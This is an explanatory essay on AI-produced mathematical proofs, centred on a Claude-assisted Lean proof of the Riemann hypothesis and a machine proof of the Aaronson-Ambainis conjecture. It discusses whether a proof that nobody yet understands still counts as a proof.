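1. Number theory supplies a ceiling for certain weighted sums over the primes up to x. On an endless supply of long stretches of numbers, the sums never rise above a level only slightly larger than √x.
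2. A zero to the right of the line would break through that ceiling. If it lay at 0.6, for example, it would add a wave to the primes that grew like x^0.6. By the time x reached 10²⁰, this would be a hundred times √x. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Mathematicians understand the second and third stages well. The difficult part is the ceiling, which the proof gets from chains of "theta lifts". A theta lift is an established way to convert a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The proof uses about √x of them in a row, or roughly a thousand when x is a million. Alpöge credited Claude with suggesting that length.

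### A machine's proof that people have understood

Earlier the same month, a machine proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system built by the company Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. This proof has a Lean certificate too. But Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote on his blog that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

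The theorem is about cubes in many dimensions. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a list of n zeros and ones. The possible lists are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with one direction for each digit. If a quantum computer reads only a few digits, a fairly simple polynomial gives its probability of answering "yes" at each corner. According to the conjecture, unless this probability is nearly the same at every corner, at least one direction noticeably affects it. An ordinary computer can read the digit for that direction, find the next important one, and continue, so on most inputs it can match the quantum computer without reading exponentially more digits.

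Nobody can picture a thousand-dimensional cube, and a machine found the proof, but people still understood both the theorem and the proof. One success doesn't show that every machine proof will be as accessible, since this conjecture may have happened to have a proof that suits human readers.

### Length, exposition and missing concepts

A proof can be hard to understand because it is too long to read, because it is badly explained, or because it depends on a concept its readers lack. A long proof needs more readers or a shorter argument, and a badly explained one needs a better writer. Readers who lack a concept have to learn it, and the concept would be alien only if nobody could learn it.

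The Riemann proof was clearly too long, and its original code had no explanatory comments, according to Maier. But readers can infer little about its ideas from its length. In September 2026 Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fukui puts at more than 13 million lines. Number theorists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. So a machine proof can run to millions of lines even when people already have a good explanation of the result.

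In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests judging a proof by its size relative to a library of concepts that its readers share. If a 10,000-line proof repeats the same 30-line argument 200 times, the repeats take up 6,000 lines. Stating the argument once and citing it in one line each time, which psychologists would call chunking, takes 230 lines and shortens the proof to 4,230. Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, and built software that replaced familiar patterns in code with their names.

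The shortened Riemann proof fits this idea fairly well. Takamatsu and colleagues found that its items average 13.6 lines, about the same as before, but that there are less than a thirtieth as many. Size can't be the only factor, however, because readers sometimes need extra lines. The edition that Sernau calls readable is about four times as long as the compact one.

There is much less evidence for missing concepts. The pieces of the proof that people have mapped have familiar names, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. They come from so many fields that few readers know them all, and Alpöge himself had not mastered them all, but readers can learn the ones they lack from people who know them. Lean also limits how strange a concept in a proof can be, because every new term must be defined using earlier ones, going back to a library that people built. So people can in principle describe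 every concept in the proof, even if some definitions are too long for anyone to use.

Lean doesn't record how Claude came to suggest a chain of √x lifts. Claude might have combined things it had read, as a well-informed person would, or it might have relied on a concept that only machines have and that the finished proof doesn't mention.

The strongest reason for caution is that the work is only two weeks old. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, wrote on 24 November that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contained new ideas. If experts still could not follow a short, well-written version after years of trying, that would be some evidence for an alien concept, though they would also need to rule out a mistake in the exposition. Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of another famous conjecture in 2012, without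 machine help, and most mathematicians still don't accept it. Two leading experts concluded in 2018 that it had a gap, which he denies.

### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to understand a proof and share it with one another. They concede that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence is that somebody could in principle expand each one into a complete formal argument, which makes the formal version look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of machine proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal, because an ordinary proof lets people work through it and see for themselves why the theorem is true, and a formal one may not.

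Mathematicians already take each other's word for a great deal. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui no referee ever read the whole. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that somebody understood each part. But somebody may soon understand each part of the Riemann proof too. If something has to be understood to be a proof, Sernau's files would then become one without a single line changing. It seems more natural to say that they were already a proof before people understood them.

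On the opposing view, a checked proof is knowledge whether or not anyone follows it. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now delete the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from those results without knowing anything about theta lifts. They must still trust the checkers and the people who wrote the formal statement. This is a kind of reliance on testimony, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

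Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who does mathematics as an outsider, holds this view and cites his own failed proof as evidence. He had written 60 pages arguing that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A sceptical reviewer suggested that he formalise the proof in Lean, and doing so forced him to state a claim he had passed over. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of polynomials, but he needed to show that their values are never square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, when t is 0. In this case formal checking improved his understanding by showing him exactly what he had not proved.

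Fukui still thinks mathematicians owe an "understanding debt" on the Riemann proof. Unless someone understands why a chain of √x theta lifts works, nobody can apply the idea to another problem. The two sides agree that understanding matters and that the proof has not yet provided much of it. They disagree about whether to call it a proof in the meantime, which matters for who gets the credit but has little effect on whether people will come to understand it.

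Bessis (2026) argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that theorems were never the main product of mathematics. Bessis is a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, and his motto is Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding". He distinguishes official mathematics, in which theorems follow mechanically from axioms, from secret mathematics, the mental techniques mathematicians use to make sense of the official kind. He says his second-best theorem was shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians adopted those definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book.

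If Bessis is right, the most valuable thing in the Riemann proof may be a concept that nobody has extracted yet. Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* describes an earlier case in which answers came faster than explanations. Early in his career, he quickly proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but his papers assumed a background that few readers had. Within a few years, people were leaving the field because they thought he was solving all its problems. He came to believe that they had wanted to understand foliations more than they wanted his answers. When he later made a major advance in three-dimensional geometry, he spent much more of his time teaching other people how he thought about it.
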